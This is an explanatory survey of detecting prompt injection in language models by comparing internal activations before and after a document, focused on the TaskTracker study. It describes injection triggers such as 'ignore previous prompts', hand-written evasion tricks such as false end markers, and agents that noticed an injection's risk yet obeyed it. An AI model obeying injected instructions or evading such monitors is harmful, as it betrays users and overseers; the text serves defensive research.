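# Comparing a language model's internal state before and after an input as a way to monitor it

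## What is subtracted from what when a model's internal state is compared across an input?

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts how it continues. Chat assistants and AI agents run on such models, and much of what they process comes from neither the user nor the developer, such as web pages, emails and the output of other software. Some of this material changes what the model does next, occasionally because someone wrote it for that purpose. One way to detect this would be to record the numbers inside the model before and after it processes a piece of text, then subtract the first recording from the second. The subtraction is simple, but choosing the two recordings is harder, and a poor choice produces a difference that has little to do with the model's behaviour.

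### Tokens, layers and activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a neural network design that works on tokens (whole words, fragments of words, punctuation marks). The model looks up a vector, meaning a list of numbers, for each token of its input and sends these vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer has an attention step, in which a token's vector takes in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward step, which processes each token position separately. Both steps add their output to the existing vector instead of replacing it. The running total at each position is the residual stream. For a model built like GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, gives the update as

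$$x^{(l+1)} = x^{(l)} + \text{Attn}^{(l)}(\text{LN}(x^{(l)})) + \text{FFN}^{(l)}(\text{LN}(h^{(l)}))$$

Here $x^{(l)}$ is the residual stream entering layer $l$, $h^{(l)}$ is that stream after attention has added its output, and LN is a normalisation that brings a vector to a standard scale before the next step uses it.

An activation is the vector at one layer for one token. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector, so a 1,000-token document produces 32,000 vectors, or about 131 million numbers. Monitoring methods keep only a few of these vectors, often from the last token of the input. The model computes its next token from that position, which is the only one with access to the whole input.

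Researchers usually train a linear probe to classify an activation $h$. The probe multiplies each number in $h$ by a learned weight and adds the products and a constant to get a score, $z = w \cdot h + b$, which a fixed function turns into a probability. Training needs labelled examples, such as activations from harmless documents and from documents with an injected instruction (an instruction in material that the model should treat only as data). If the probe works, a flat boundary separates the two groups. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) points out that this doesn't establish whether the model uses that boundary.

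ROC AUC (some papers write AUROC) measures how well a detector separates bad documents from harmless ones. It is the chance that a random bad document scores higher than a random harmless one. Suppose a probe scores three bad documents 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three harmless ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The bad document scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

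AUC measures how well the probe ranks documents, but a working monitor also needs a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, this probe catches two of the three bad documents and flags one of the three harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 33%. Raising the threshold to 0.65 removes the false alarm and still catches the same two bad documents. With real data, a higher threshold can rarely remove false alarms without missing more bad documents. Harmless material is also usually far more common than harmful material, and even a 1% false-positive rate produces 100 false alarms per 10,000 harmless documents.

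### The activation delta

The activation delta is the later activation minus the earlier one,

$$\Delta_\ell = h_\ell^{\text{after}} - h_\ell^{\text{before}}$$

with both vectors from the same model, with the same weights, at the same layer $\ell$. The subtraction runs coordinate by coordinate, so the delta has as many numbers as each state. What "before" and "after" refer to varies a good deal from one paper to the next.

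The version closest to the monitoring problem puts a document between the two readings. If $h_\ell(x)$ is the activation at the last token of an input $x$, then

$$\Delta_\ell = h_\ell(\text{task} + \text{document}) - h_\ell(\text{task})$$

Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, built TaskTracker, a detector for injected instructions, on this difference.

The natural unit for comparison over a conversation is the turn. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, average the activations over all the tokens of a turn and track how far each average lies along one chosen direction. Averaging reduces the effect of any single word, which makes slow movement easier to see, but it also hides where within the turn a change happened.

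A much finer comparison is between neighbouring tokens of the model's own output. In *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, Furuya and Tanimura (2026) compute the length $\|h_t^\ell - h_{t-1}^\ell\|$ at every step of generation. (They also subtract each layer's vector from the next layer's at a single token, but that follows the processing of one token through the network and is not an activation delta.) No outside text arrives between these readings. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) points out that a model processes a prompt under a fixed context but increasingly writes the context itself during generation. A jump between two generated tokens may therefore reflect the word the model has just produced, and it would be a mistake to read it as the effect of a document.

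With paired prompts, the experimenter writes two prompts that differ in one trait, runs each separately and subtracts one internal state from the other, so the comparison is not between earlier and later states. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) uses pairs that contain the same multiple-choice question but end in different answer letters, one for the behaviour of interest, such as sycophancy, and one for its opposite. The average of many such differences is a contrast direction, against which one can measure the change in the model's internal state across a document or conversation.

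### Why the earlier tokens stay the same

Suppose a user's question takes up tokens 1 to 40 and a retrieved document takes up tokens 41 to 900. Subtracting the model's internal state at token 40 before the document is added from its state at token 40 afterwards gives zero in every coordinate at every layer, apart from rounding error. The difference would be zero even if the document contained a highly effective injected instruction, so it can't show whether the document changed anything.

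Appending text to a decoder-only model's input doesn't change its activations at earlier positions, because attention at each position draws only on that position and those before it. The first token attends only to itself, as Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) explain in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, so its activation at every layer depends only on that token. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) rely on earlier activations staying fixed to run a finished transcript through a model in a single pass and read the state the model had reached at each position.

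A document can only affect activations at positions inside it or after it. One way to measure the effect is to run the model once and read two positions, such as token 40, just before the document, and token 900, at its end. Another is to run the model twice, with and without the document, and read the last token each time. If nothing follows the document, both methods give the same numbers, because token 40 has the same activation whether or not the document comes after it. Both methods subtract the activation at token 40 from the activation at token 900, so they compare different tokens at different positions.

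Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, offer a helpful way of keeping the accounts. They trained small transformers on synthetic sequences, each generated by a hidden rule that they call the task, and found that with enough context the state at position $t$ came close to a plain sum:

$$h_t \approx \mu_t + \theta + \nu_{s_t}$$

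The first term is the average state at that position, the second belongs to the task, and the third belongs to the current token $s_t$. If the question ends in a question mark and the document in a full stop, applying the same sum to the two readings gives

$$\Delta \approx (\mu_{900} - \mu_{40}) + (\theta_{\text{after}} - \theta_{\text{before}}) + (\nu_{\text{full stop}} - \nu_{\text{question mark}})$$

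Only the middle bracket is relevant to what a monitor is meant to detect. The sum is an idealisation. It failed in one of the four experiments, where the sequences contained a hidden string of balanced brackets, and it will not hold exactly for a large model reading web pages. It is still a fair list of what goes into a raw delta.

How much the position term matters depends on the model. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (Song and Zhong, 2023) splits activations into an overall mean, a part for position, a part for the text and a remainder. With the mean removed, the size of the positional part relative to the whole was 0.76 to 0.84 in GPT-2 and only 0.07 to 0.21 in Llama 2, averaged across layers. Many newer models use rotary position encoding, which is meant to encode only the distance between two tokens. Absolute position still affects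 their attention, but Ruscio and colleagues found that in 256-token texts the effect was overwhelmingly in the first five positions and small beyond the first 25. This is fairly reassuring for a question of 40 tokens and a document of several hundred.

Length can also confound the comparison. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), the number of tokens in a programming task predicted better than chance whether the model would solve it. A probe could have scored well from length alone, so the study subtracted from each of the 2,560 coordinates the part predicted by a linear fit on prompt length. A delta across a document needs the same precaution, because inserting an instruction also makes the document longer.

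Token identity is the harder problem. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, trained probes to recover the current token from its activation. This was easiest in the earliest layers, hardest around the middle of the network, and partly possible again after that. Furuya and Tanimura exclude the embedding layer, the first layer, from their token-to-token differences because a change there shows only that the next token is a different one. Even in the carefully matched multiple-choice pairs of Panickssery and colleagues, the activations always separate by answer letter, A or B, whether or not they separate by behaviour. Separation by behaviour appears only about a third of the way through the layers.

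### Ending both inputs with the same words

The usual remedy is to run the model twice and finish both inputs with the same closing text:

- **Before:** the task, then the closing text.
- **After:** the task, then the document, then the closing text.

Both readings come from the last token of the closing text, which is now the same in both passes, so the third bracket in the sum above disappears. Because the closing text comes after the document, attention can carry the document's effect into it. Abdelnabi and colleagues wrap both inputs in a template that ends with "All requests that I am going to execute now are:". This wording also pushes the model towards representing its current instructions at the token where the state is read. A chat model's own formatting can supply fixed closing tokens without an added template. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure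 in Hidden States* (2026) reads the state at such a position, just before the reply begins, but trains its probes only on the later state.

Ending both inputs with the same text doesn't remove the effect of position, since the second input is longer, or the effect of the document's wording. Rizwan and colleagues compared sentences with a paraphrase and with a sentence that used most of the same words but meant something else. At every depth, some sentences had activations closer to those of the sentence with shared words than to those of the paraphrase. This was true of last-token activations as well as averages over all tokens, so the last token's activation reflects vocabulary as well as meaning.

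Evidence from one model suggests that the closing text hardly improves detection. When Abdelnabi and colleagues dropped their template on Mistral 7B, plots of the deltas looked noisier, but linear probes on four of the five layers tested had AUCs between 0.995 and 0.999, compared with 0.984 to 0.999 with the template. On the earliest layer, the AUC rose from 0.701 with the template to 0.894 without it. Such an early layer is unlikely to have a deep representation of instructions, so the probe was probably using the document's last token, which differs between clean and tampered documents whenever the injected instruction comes at the end. If so, the closing text is more useful for clarifying what the probe detects than for raising its score.

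Some support for holding the words fixed comes from a different problem, splitting a long text into its natural sections. *Right Reset* (2026) compares how a model processes the same later passage with and without the preceding text. This comparison recovered far more about where the section boundaries lay than looking for jumps between hidden states as the model read straight through.

### An example in three dimensions

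Take a model whose activations have three numbers instead of thousands, and suppose it gives (2, 1, 0) before a document and (3, 1, 2) after it. The delta is

$$(3, 1, 2) - (2, 1, 0) = (1, 0, 2)$$

Its length is $\sqrt{1^2 + 0^2 + 2^2} = \sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$. The cosine between the two states, which measures how nearly they point the same way (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle), is

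$$\frac{2 \cdot 3 + 1 \cdot 1 + 0 \cdot 2}{\sqrt{5} \cdot \sqrt{14}} = \frac{7}{8.37} \approx 0.84$$

This corresponds to an angle of about 33 degrees.

The delta itself, (1, 0, 2), keeps the most information. It shows that the third coordinate moved most and the second not at all, but not why. If the third coordinate happened to encode the last token, the 2 would come from a change in punctuation, and reading both states after the same closing text would reduce the delta to (1, 0, 0).

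The length of a delta measures how far the state moved, but not in which direction. The deltas (1, 0, 2) and (−1, 0, −2) both have length 2.24 but point in opposite directions. A long delta can also have little effect on the next layer. If the document had moved the state from (2, 1, 0) to (4, 2, 0), the delta would be (2, 1, 0), again of length 2.24, but the new state would be the old one doubled, with a cosine of 1 between them. The next layer would compute nearly the same thing from either state, because it normalises its input first. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) explains that what a layer computes depends far more on a state's direction than on its scale.

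The length of a difference also has to be judged against the size of the states being compared. The residual stream grows as layers add to it (more than a hundredfold across GPT-2, by Song and Zhong's measurement), so a length of 2.24 could be large at an early layer and negligible at a late one. Certain tokens also carry enormous activations that barely vary with the input, which *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) examines. If only one of the two readings is taken at such a token, the difference will come almost entirely from that mismatch.

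Cosine avoids the first of these difficulties because it ignores scale, but a value of 0.84 can't be interpreted without knowing what is normal for the model. *Lost in State Space* (2026) fed ten sentences on unrelated subjects to Mamba, a language model that keeps a running summary of the text instead of using attention. The summaries had an average cosine of 0.9999 with one another. When the study instead averaged the model's outputs over the tokens of each sentence, the figure was 0.453. A cosine of 0.84 would therefore be a large change between summaries but a close resemblance between averaged outputs. The sensible baseline is the same calculation on harmless documents.

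Harmless changes to the input can also cause large changes in the internal state. *TokDrift* (2025) compared a model's hidden states before and after rewriting computer code with different spacing or naming styles. For some spacing rules, the cosine similarity was low even in the middle layers, where one would hope the states reflect meaning rather than layout. A monitor that raised an alarm at every large change would therefore sometimes flag changes in whitespace.

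Projecting the delta onto a direction measures how far the state moved in that particular direction. The projection is the dot product of the delta and a vector of length 1 pointing that way. In the example, the projection onto (0.6, 0, 0.8) is 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2, nearly the delta's full length, while the projection onto (0, 1, 0) is 0. Unlike a length, a projection has a sign, and how informative it is depends on the direction chosen.

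### The monitoring hypothesis

Every document changes the model's state at the closing token, so a difference between the states before and after the document does not by itself show that the document changed what the model is about to do. Monitoring depends on the hypothesis that such a change leaves a trace in the activations before any output appears, and that a detector can distinguish this trace from the ordinary effects of reading.

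There is decent evidence for the part about timing, at least for simple decisions. Esakkiraja and colleagues gave two reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, requests they could handle with or without calling a software tool. A probe on the state just before the first word of reasoning predicted the eventual choice with an AUC above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks. The choice became harder to predict about 5% of the way into the reasoning, then predictable again by the end. The signal also affected the decision. Adding or subtracting the corresponding direction flipped 7% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark, while a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none.

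Those experiments used a single state, with no subtraction, and nobody was trying to fool the model. They also don't show how much the activations reveal beyond the text itself. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested this on mathematical and similar reasoning by predicting whether the final answer would be correct after 48 tokens, before any answer had appeared. A probe on the hidden states reached an AUC of 0.758, compared with 0.641 for a word-frequency classifier on the same text. Language models fine-tuned to read the text were stronger than the word-frequency classifier, and the probe did not outperform all of them.

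A model can also be exposed to an instruction and ignore it. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* trains its probes to detect exposure. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) labels part of its data by what the model eventually wrote, for example whether the response was harmful, which is closer to what the hypothesis is about. The hypothesis would fail for deltas if documents that don't change the model's behaviour moved its state as far, and in the same directions, as documents that do. It would also fail if behaviour often changed while the delta looked ordinary.

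## Can the difference across a document show that the model has picked up a new instruction?

TaskTracker was the first large test of whether an instruction injected into a document changes a model's internal state in a recognisable way. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues trained detectors for six open models with 3.8 billion to 70 billion parameters (*Are you still on track!?*, 2024, published in 2025 as *Get my drift?*). The detectors separated clean documents from those with an injected instruction almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.994 at the best layer of every model. But the readings were about as large whether or not the model followed the instruction, so it isn't clear what the detectors detect.

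A trustworthy user asks an assistant to do something with a possibly untrustworthy document, such as answer a question from it. Abdelnabi and colleagues split an injected instruction into a trigger (a build-up such as "ignore previous prompts") and a payload (the request itself). They count any response to the payload as a security failure, even if the payload is a harmless trivia question. They compare this rule to operating systems that let a region of memory hold data or run as code, but never both. On this view, a detector only has to catch the model taking on a task from the document, whether or not the task is malicious.

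### From two passes to one score

TaskTracker runs the model twice, once on the user's task alone and once on the task and the document. Both inputs are wrapped in the template that asks the model to list the requests it is about to execute. TaskTracker takes the difference between the two internal states at the last token, where the list would begin, so the model never writes the list.

The simpler of the two detectors is a linear probe. It applies logistic regression to the delta at one layer to estimate how likely the document is to contain an injected instruction.

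The other detector is a small neural network that turns the activations from several layers into an embedding, here a vector of 1,024 numbers with a fixed length. It learns from triplets: the user's task alone, the same task with a clean document, and a poisoned example, meaning one whose document contains an injected instruction. If $d$ is the squared distance between two embeddings, the penalty for a triplet is

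$$\max\big(0,\; d(\text{task}, \text{clean}) - d(\text{task}, \text{poisoned}) + 0.3\big)$$

If the clean example lies 0.2 from the task alone and the poisoned one lies 1.3 from it, the penalty is zero. If the poisoned example lies only 0.4 away, the penalty is 0.1, and training pushes it farther from the task alone. With the obvious triplets, in which the clean and poisoned examples share the same task and document, the penalty soon fell to almost nothing, but the network did poorly on new data. The researchers had more success when they searched batches of 2,500 for poisoned examples, with any task and any document, that still incurred a penalty.

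This detector embeds the states from both passes and raises an alarm if the distance between the embeddings exceeds a threshold. It does not use the raw delta, because the network transforms each state before comparing them. This matters for interpreting the study, since most of the follow-up experiments report embedding distances and only a few use the logistic regression. The distances also have no common scale across models. Clean documents averaged 0.18 for Mistral 7B, 0.20 for Llama-3 8B and 0.55 for Mixtral 8x7B.

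### What the detectors learned from

The training documents came from SQuAD, a collection of paragraphs with questions about them. The user's task was usually one of these questions and sometimes a generic job such as summarising or translating. To poison a document, the researchers inserted a second task at its beginning, middle or end. They took the inserted tasks from trivia questions, generic language tasks and Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. They took the triggers from a list of 542 written by GPT-4. This gave 418,110 clean examples and the same number of poisoned counterparts. None of the tasks inserted for training was a malicious request or a jailbreak, which is text meant to get round a model's safety training. The researchers labelled each example by whether it contained an injected instruction, regardless of how the model would have responded to it.

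The test set had 31,134 examples of each kind and was deliberately different from the training set. Its payloads were programming tasks, harmful questions and jailbreaks, and its triggers imitated known attacks. The logistic regression was therefore first applied to attacks during testing. The embedding network benefited slightly and indirectly from earlier attack data, because the researchers kept the version that did best on a validation set containing other attacks.

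They also guarded against a detector that had merely learned to flag longer documents. The clean test documents came from HotPotQA, another question-answering collection, whose examples typically run to several paragraphs, while nearly all the payloads went into SQuAD passages. A detector that relied on length would have failed badly. But this choice of documents also means that the clean and poisoned test documents come from different sources. The detectors couldn't have learned that difference in training, because both classes came from SQuAD, but it could still have shifted the scores in either direction. Microsoft's *TaskTracker*, the project's public code, includes the trained detectors and scripts that rebuild the dataset, so others can check whether it did.

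### Scores by layer

The logistic regression had these AUCs on the test set:

| Layer | Phi-3 3.8B | Mistral 7B | Llama-3 8B | Phi-3 14B | Mixtral 8x7B | Llama-3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.724 | 0.701 | 0.738 | 0.616 | 0.829 | 0.668 |
| 7 | 0.997 | 0.984 | 0.955 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.968 |
| 15 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.999 | 0.994 |
| 23 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.994 | 0.993 | 0.999 | 0.990 |
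| 31 | 0.996 | 0.999 | 0.972 | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.994 |

Layer 0 is the exception. The last token is the same in both passes, so the delta at that layer contains only what a single round of attention has added. By layer 7, the delta already contains enough information for an AUC above 0.95 in every model.

Llama-3 70B has 80 layers, and its scores decline in the second half of the network, from 0.968 at layer 39 to 0.963 at layers 47 and 55, 0.937 at layer 63, and 0.933 at layers 71 and 79. Abdelnabi and colleagues report the decline without explaining it. The last layer is therefore not necessarily the best one to read. Similarly, in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, which uses only the later state, the most predictive layer was the second of 32 in one model and the 38th of 78 in another.

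The embedding detector was slightly weaker, and its performance depended much more on which layers it used. Its best AUCs ranged from 0.983 to 0.994 across the five models with published figures, but its AUC was only 0.833 on the middle layers of Llama-3 70B. For four of the five models, the best range was the earliest one tested, which was layers 0 to 5 in the smaller models and 1 to 15 in Llama-3 70B. The exception was Mistral 7B, where the last 15 layers worked best. I would not expect a detector of redirected intentions to work best so close to the input.

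Two other results suggest that the test set is fairly easy. Training on 5% of the training data, about 40,000 examples, was enough to reach an AUC of 0.9986. Prompt Guard, a classifier from Meta that reads only the text, scored 0.974 on the same test set, compared with 0.996 for the logistic regression on Phi-3 14B.

### Could it be reacting to something else?

An instruction to write Python in the middle of a paragraph about the Amazon changes the subject, and a detector might respond to that change alone. To check, the researchers built 1,204 poisoned examples in which the user's question and the injected question were both about the same paragraph. The injected question followed the words "Now also please answer the following:". On Phi-3 3.8B, the AUC was 0.98 at layer 0 and at least 0.991 at the four later layers. The paper reports the same five AUCs for another test, in which the user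 and the injection each asked for a translation into a different language. That may be a coincidence, but a copying error seems more likely, in which case the results of one of the two tests are missing.

The more demanding control put questions in the clean documents too. GPT-4 wrote each question and its answer into the passage as ordinary prose, using phrases like "you may be wondering", while the poisoned documents contained similar questions as direct requests. The early layers then separated clean from poisoned documents only slightly better than chance, with AUCs of 0.618 at layer 0 and 0.577 at layer 7. The later layers separated them almost as well as before, with AUCs of 0.989 at layer 15, 0.997 at layer 23 and 0.994 at layer 31.

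This is the best evidence in the study that the later layers respond to something beyond topic and vocabulary. It also helps explain the early layers, because layer 0 of the same model behaved roughly as a detector of extra length or question-like wording would. It scored 0.98 when the clean documents had no added question, 0.618 when they did, and 0.724 on the main test set, where the clean documents were the longer ones.

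The control's clean sentences don't tell anyone to do anything, so it can't show whether the detector distinguishes a request to the model from a request to somebody else. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) tested harmless instructions to other people, such as a reminder to bring a laptop to a workshop. Probes trained in the standard way on the later state alone flagged a median of 90% of these instructions in applications included in their training data. Kale and Vishwanath point out that TaskTracker's comparison holds the conversation fixed, which removes one shortcut those probes used, how far the conversation had progressed. This would not by itself stop a detector from reacting to text that resembles an instruction.

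Other controls changed how the injection was worded. They used the embedding detector, and the averages below are distances from the user's task alone:

| Document | Llama-3 8B | Mixtral 8x7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| Injection with a trigger | 1.30 | 1.57 | 0.98 |
| Injection without a trigger | 0.67 | 1.35 | 0.82 |
| Injection that announces the end of the document | 1.19 | 1.46 | 1.09 |
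| Injection that tells the model to keep it secret | 1.40 | 1.65 | 1.13 |
| Injection that denies being a new instruction | 1.18 | 1.57 | 1.00 |

When the payload had no trigger and followed only a polite "please answer the following", the distance for Llama-3 8B fell by about half but stayed well above the distance for clean documents. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest that the detector may generalise imperfectly to plain wording, or that the model may respond less to a weakly phrased request. The second explanation is plausible because earlier research found that models obey insistent injections more often, but we can't tell from these distances which is right.

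The bottom three rows are attempts at evasion. In one, the user's task marked the start and end of the document and told the model never to obey anything in between, and the injection included a false end marker. Another injection ordered the model to follow its instruction without ever mentioning it, and the third described the extra task as a step towards the user's own. The distance stayed large in all three cases, and ordering the model not to mention the instruction increased it. But these tricks were written by hand, and the researchers didn't search for wording that would shrink the distance.

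Injections in German, French, Italian, Spanish and Arabic had an average distance of 1.20 on Mixtral, a little below the 1.35 for English without a trigger. Their position in the document made little difference. Clean and poisoned documents could still be told apart when the user asked for two things at once, which never happened in training, so the detector was not simply counting tasks. Surprisingly, jailbreaks gave smaller distances than short requests in some models. The researchers suggest that a short instruction in the middle of ordinary prose contrasts sharply with the text around it, and that a long jailbreak dilutes this contrast. Many jailbreaks also consist largely of scene-setting, such as describing a character to play, and contain few clear instructions.

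The logistic regression worked even without the template, but the embedding detector depended on it more. With Mistral 7B's later layers combined, the embedding detector's AUC fell from 0.994 with the template to 0.604 without it, although some single layers still reached 0.978 and 0.990.

### Following the distance word by word

If an injection changes the model's internal state, the change should begin where the injection does. The researchers split documents into words and recomputed the embedding distance after each word, as if the document had ended there. In a clean example on Mixtral, the distance fluctuated within a low range. In a poisoned example, it began to rise at the first words of the injection and kept rising as more of the instruction was included. Averages over 2,300 poisoned examples showed the same pattern, as did a repeat with 2,000 examples on Mistral 7B.

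The timing is useful evidence because the readings within a single document are low up to a certain word and rise after it. A comparison between two whole documents is harder to interpret, since they differ in many ways. The gradual rise also supports reading the state at the end of the document, after the model has processed the whole instruction. The method is still preliminary as a way of finding an injection. The published curves show a clear trend on average, but not how often one could pick out the right sentence in a single document, and the method requires many more passes than ordinary detection.

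### Messier documents

The near-perfect scores come from encyclopaedia-style paragraphs with a request pasted in. Abdelnabi and colleagues also tested on a private set of about 13,000 examples closer to what a deployed system might receive. It included documents over 10,000 tokens long, several languages, unusual encodings, computer code, synthetic emails, and very subtly worded injections. Without retraining, the logistic regression on Phi-3 14B had an AUC of 0.934, compared with 0.996 on the main test set. This means it ranked the clean document above the poisoned one in 6.6% of clean-poisoned pairs, compared with 0.4% on the main test set.

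Retraining on a modest amount of data from the same collection raised the AUC to 0.989, recovering most of the loss. Prompt Guard, which had not trained on this kind of data either, fell to 0.728, while a proprietary text classifier that had trained on similar data scored 0.959. So the delta transferred better than Prompt Guard did. AUC doesn't measure whether a threshold chosen on one kind of document still works on another.

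Chat logs are a particularly awkward case, because they are full of instructions that somebody really did address to an AI system. The researchers took 1,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of exchanges with ChatGPT, and had Mixtral process them as material to summarise. Nobody had tampered with them. The user's task came in three versions:

- The first asked for a summary of the conversation. The average distance was 1.15.
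- The second added that the model should not follow instructions in the conversation, because they came from an earlier session, and marked where the conversation began and ended. The average was 1.03.
- The third repeated the warning in capitals and explained the markers. The average was 0.54.

Clean documents averaged 0.55, and poisoned documents with a trigger averaged 1.57. A threshold halfway between clean documents and injections without a trigger would be 0.95, and the average chat log would exceed it under either of the first two wordings. With the third wording, the chat logs scored about the same as clean text.

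Abdelnabi and colleagues conclude that the method detects instructions the model is likely to attend to, and elsewhere that activations may better reflect which ones it is likely to execute. The experiment shows that the reading depends on context. The conversations were the same each time, so a detector that simply looked for imperative sentences would have given similar results for all three versions. The evidence about execution is weaker because nobody reported how often Mixtral obeyed instructions in the chat logs under each wording, so we can't compare the distances with its behaviour.

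The warnings might also reduce the distance simply by making the user's task longer and more emphatic, whatever the model does with the conversation. They are part of that task, so they appear in both passes. The tests with false end markers are some evidence against this, because they also had a warning in the user's task and the injections still averaged 1.46 on Mixtral. But that warning was shorter, and the injection was designed to defeat it.

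### Obeyed, refused or ignored

The study briefly reports how models behaved when they were given the poisoned examples without the template and allowed to answer normally. GPT-4 compared each answer with the injected task and labelled it "executed" if the model had carried out the task at least in part, "rejected" if it had mentioned the task and declined, or "not detected" if the answer contained no reaction to the task. In one published example, the model wrote the Python function that the injection requested and then explained a method of exchanging cryptographic keys. In another, it answered a question about network packets but did not respond to an injected request to list some even numbers.

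The average embedding distances for the three groups were comparable. Abdelnabi and colleagues see this as an advantage because the problem becomes detecting that the model has registered another task, which is easier than predicting whether an attack will succeed. They call this drift in the tasks "perceived" by the model, rather than drift in its behaviour.

A detector that responds equally to successful and failed injections is reasonable for finding attacks, since an attempted injection is worth knowing about even if it fails. But this is a serious limitation if the detector is meant to warn that the model is about to act differently. In the agents that Kale and Vishwanath tested, one common style of injection succeeded in 9% to 30% of runs. For that style, such a detector would mostly flag attacks that the agent was going to ignore.

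The result also fits poorly with the claim that distances track what a model is likely to execute. A model has to represent a request in some form before it can decline it, which can account for the rejected cases. The cases with no reaction are harder to explain. Perhaps the model represented the injected task as a request and then answered only the user, in which case the distance would measure perceived instructions. Or the distance may measure the presence of request-like text, and the chat logs scored lower under the third wording for some other reason.

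I don't think the comparison can settle this, because its design made similar distances likely from the start. The network was penalised in training for placing any poisoned example close to the user's task, and it never received information about whether the model obeyed. Large distances for all three groups are therefore the expected result of that training, and the underlying activations could still differ between obeyed and ignored instructions in ways the network wasn't trained to preserve. Also, as far as the paper describes the procedure, the distances came from passes with the template and the answers from passes without it, so the state and the behaviour belong to different prompts. The template tells the model to list requests, which may well make an injected task more prominent even when the model would have skipped it in an ordinary answer.

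The model also answered each example only once. Language models usually choose among possible next words at random, so a model may obey an injection on one attempt and ignore it on the next. Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge that some of the ignored injections might have succeeded on another try. Even with more answers per example, the state at the last token of the prompt could at best be used to estimate the odds that the model will obey. That state exists before the first random choice, so for a given prompt it is the same in runs that go on to obey and runs that don't.

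### Where obedience becomes visible

Later experiments suggest that a model's activations at least show how likely it is to obey an injected instruction. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied five models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, mainly Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers. The models played a customer service agent and received attacks meant to make them abandon the role. A probe could distinguish attacks from harmless questions with at least 80% accuracy at every layer, including the first. To find out which layers affected whether the model obeyed, the researchers took runs in which it had complied with an attack, replaced the last prompt token's activation at one layer with the average from runs in which it had resisted, and let the model continue.

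The replacement had little effect up to layer 18. At layer 24 it turned compliance into resistance in about 90% of cases, while random vectors of the same size had a much smaller effect. None of the five models was very sensitive to the replacement in the first 44% of its layers. For prompts that worked only some of the time, replacing the activation at layer 24 with the average from resistant runs raised the probability of resistance from 0.57 to 0.93. Using the average from compliant runs left it almost unchanged, at 0.54.

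So in these models, an attack can be detected from the state many layers before the state has much influence on whether the model obeys. If TaskTracker's models are similar, this would help explain its executed-or-not result. The embedding detector for Llama-3 8B and Mixtral worked best on layers 0 to 5, and the distance experiments apparently used the best version for each model. Those layers would be good for detecting the injected text but poor for predicting how the model will respond to it. A fairer test would train the logistic regression on deltas from later layers, with the model's eventual behaviour as the label.

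That test may still work poorly for injections inside documents. In their main experiment, Wen and colleagues put the attacks in the user's own message. When they put attacks into retrieved text on 300 different topics, replacing the state with the average from resistant runs changed at most 43.3% of outcomes, and a random vector of the same size was equally effective. The variety of topics had apparently obscured the signal in the average. A cleaner contrast, taken from the direct attacks, changed 95.5% of outcomes in a separate pilot with 44 cases, so a better method may be able to isolate the signal. The effect of a single token was much weaker in reasoning models and in agents that act over many steps, where the decision may be spread over text the model has not yet written.

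Experiments on agents also provide the clearest evidence that detecting an injection is different from predicting whether the model will obey it. At their best layers, the exposure probes in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* had AUCs of 0.934 to 0.979 across eight models, on tasks, attacks and agent instructions that were all new to the probes. The researchers then used a language model to rewrite injections repeatedly and kept the versions that took over the agent. Without retraining, the probes for the two models tested still detected these injections with AUCs of 0.999 and 0.992, even though the agents had obeyed them.

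The same researchers examined the written reasoning at 634 points where a probe had correctly flagged an injection. In the two main kinds of failure, the agent either never mentioned the risk in its reasoning or mentioned it and went ahead anyway. When the reasoning contained an effective defence, the attack eventually failed 92.9% of the time. For reasoning models, a good indication of what the agent will do may therefore appear only after TaskTracker takes its second reading.

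A high score also doesn't show what the new instruction is. Abdelnabi and colleagues had the model finish the template's sentence and list its requests, but it often gave generic answers, such as a promise to understand the context, or invented tasks. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, instead trained a separate interpreter to turn a model's hidden states into a list of the instructions it was under, with rewards for instructions that were present and penalties for unsupported ones. The interpreter did better than earlier methods of translating activations into text, especially on injected and hidden objectives. A monitor could use such lists to compare the tasks before and after a document by name, though the model won't necessarily follow every instruction listed.

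## How can a difference be read as a change in a particular trait?

TaskTracker's distances indicate that a document has changed the model's internal state, but not how it changed. The model might have become more willing to flatter the user or less willing to refuse a request, or the document might only have introduced a new subject. Projecting the delta onto a contrast direction can help distinguish these cases, but the accuracy of the reading depends on how well the direction matches the trait, which varies a great deal.

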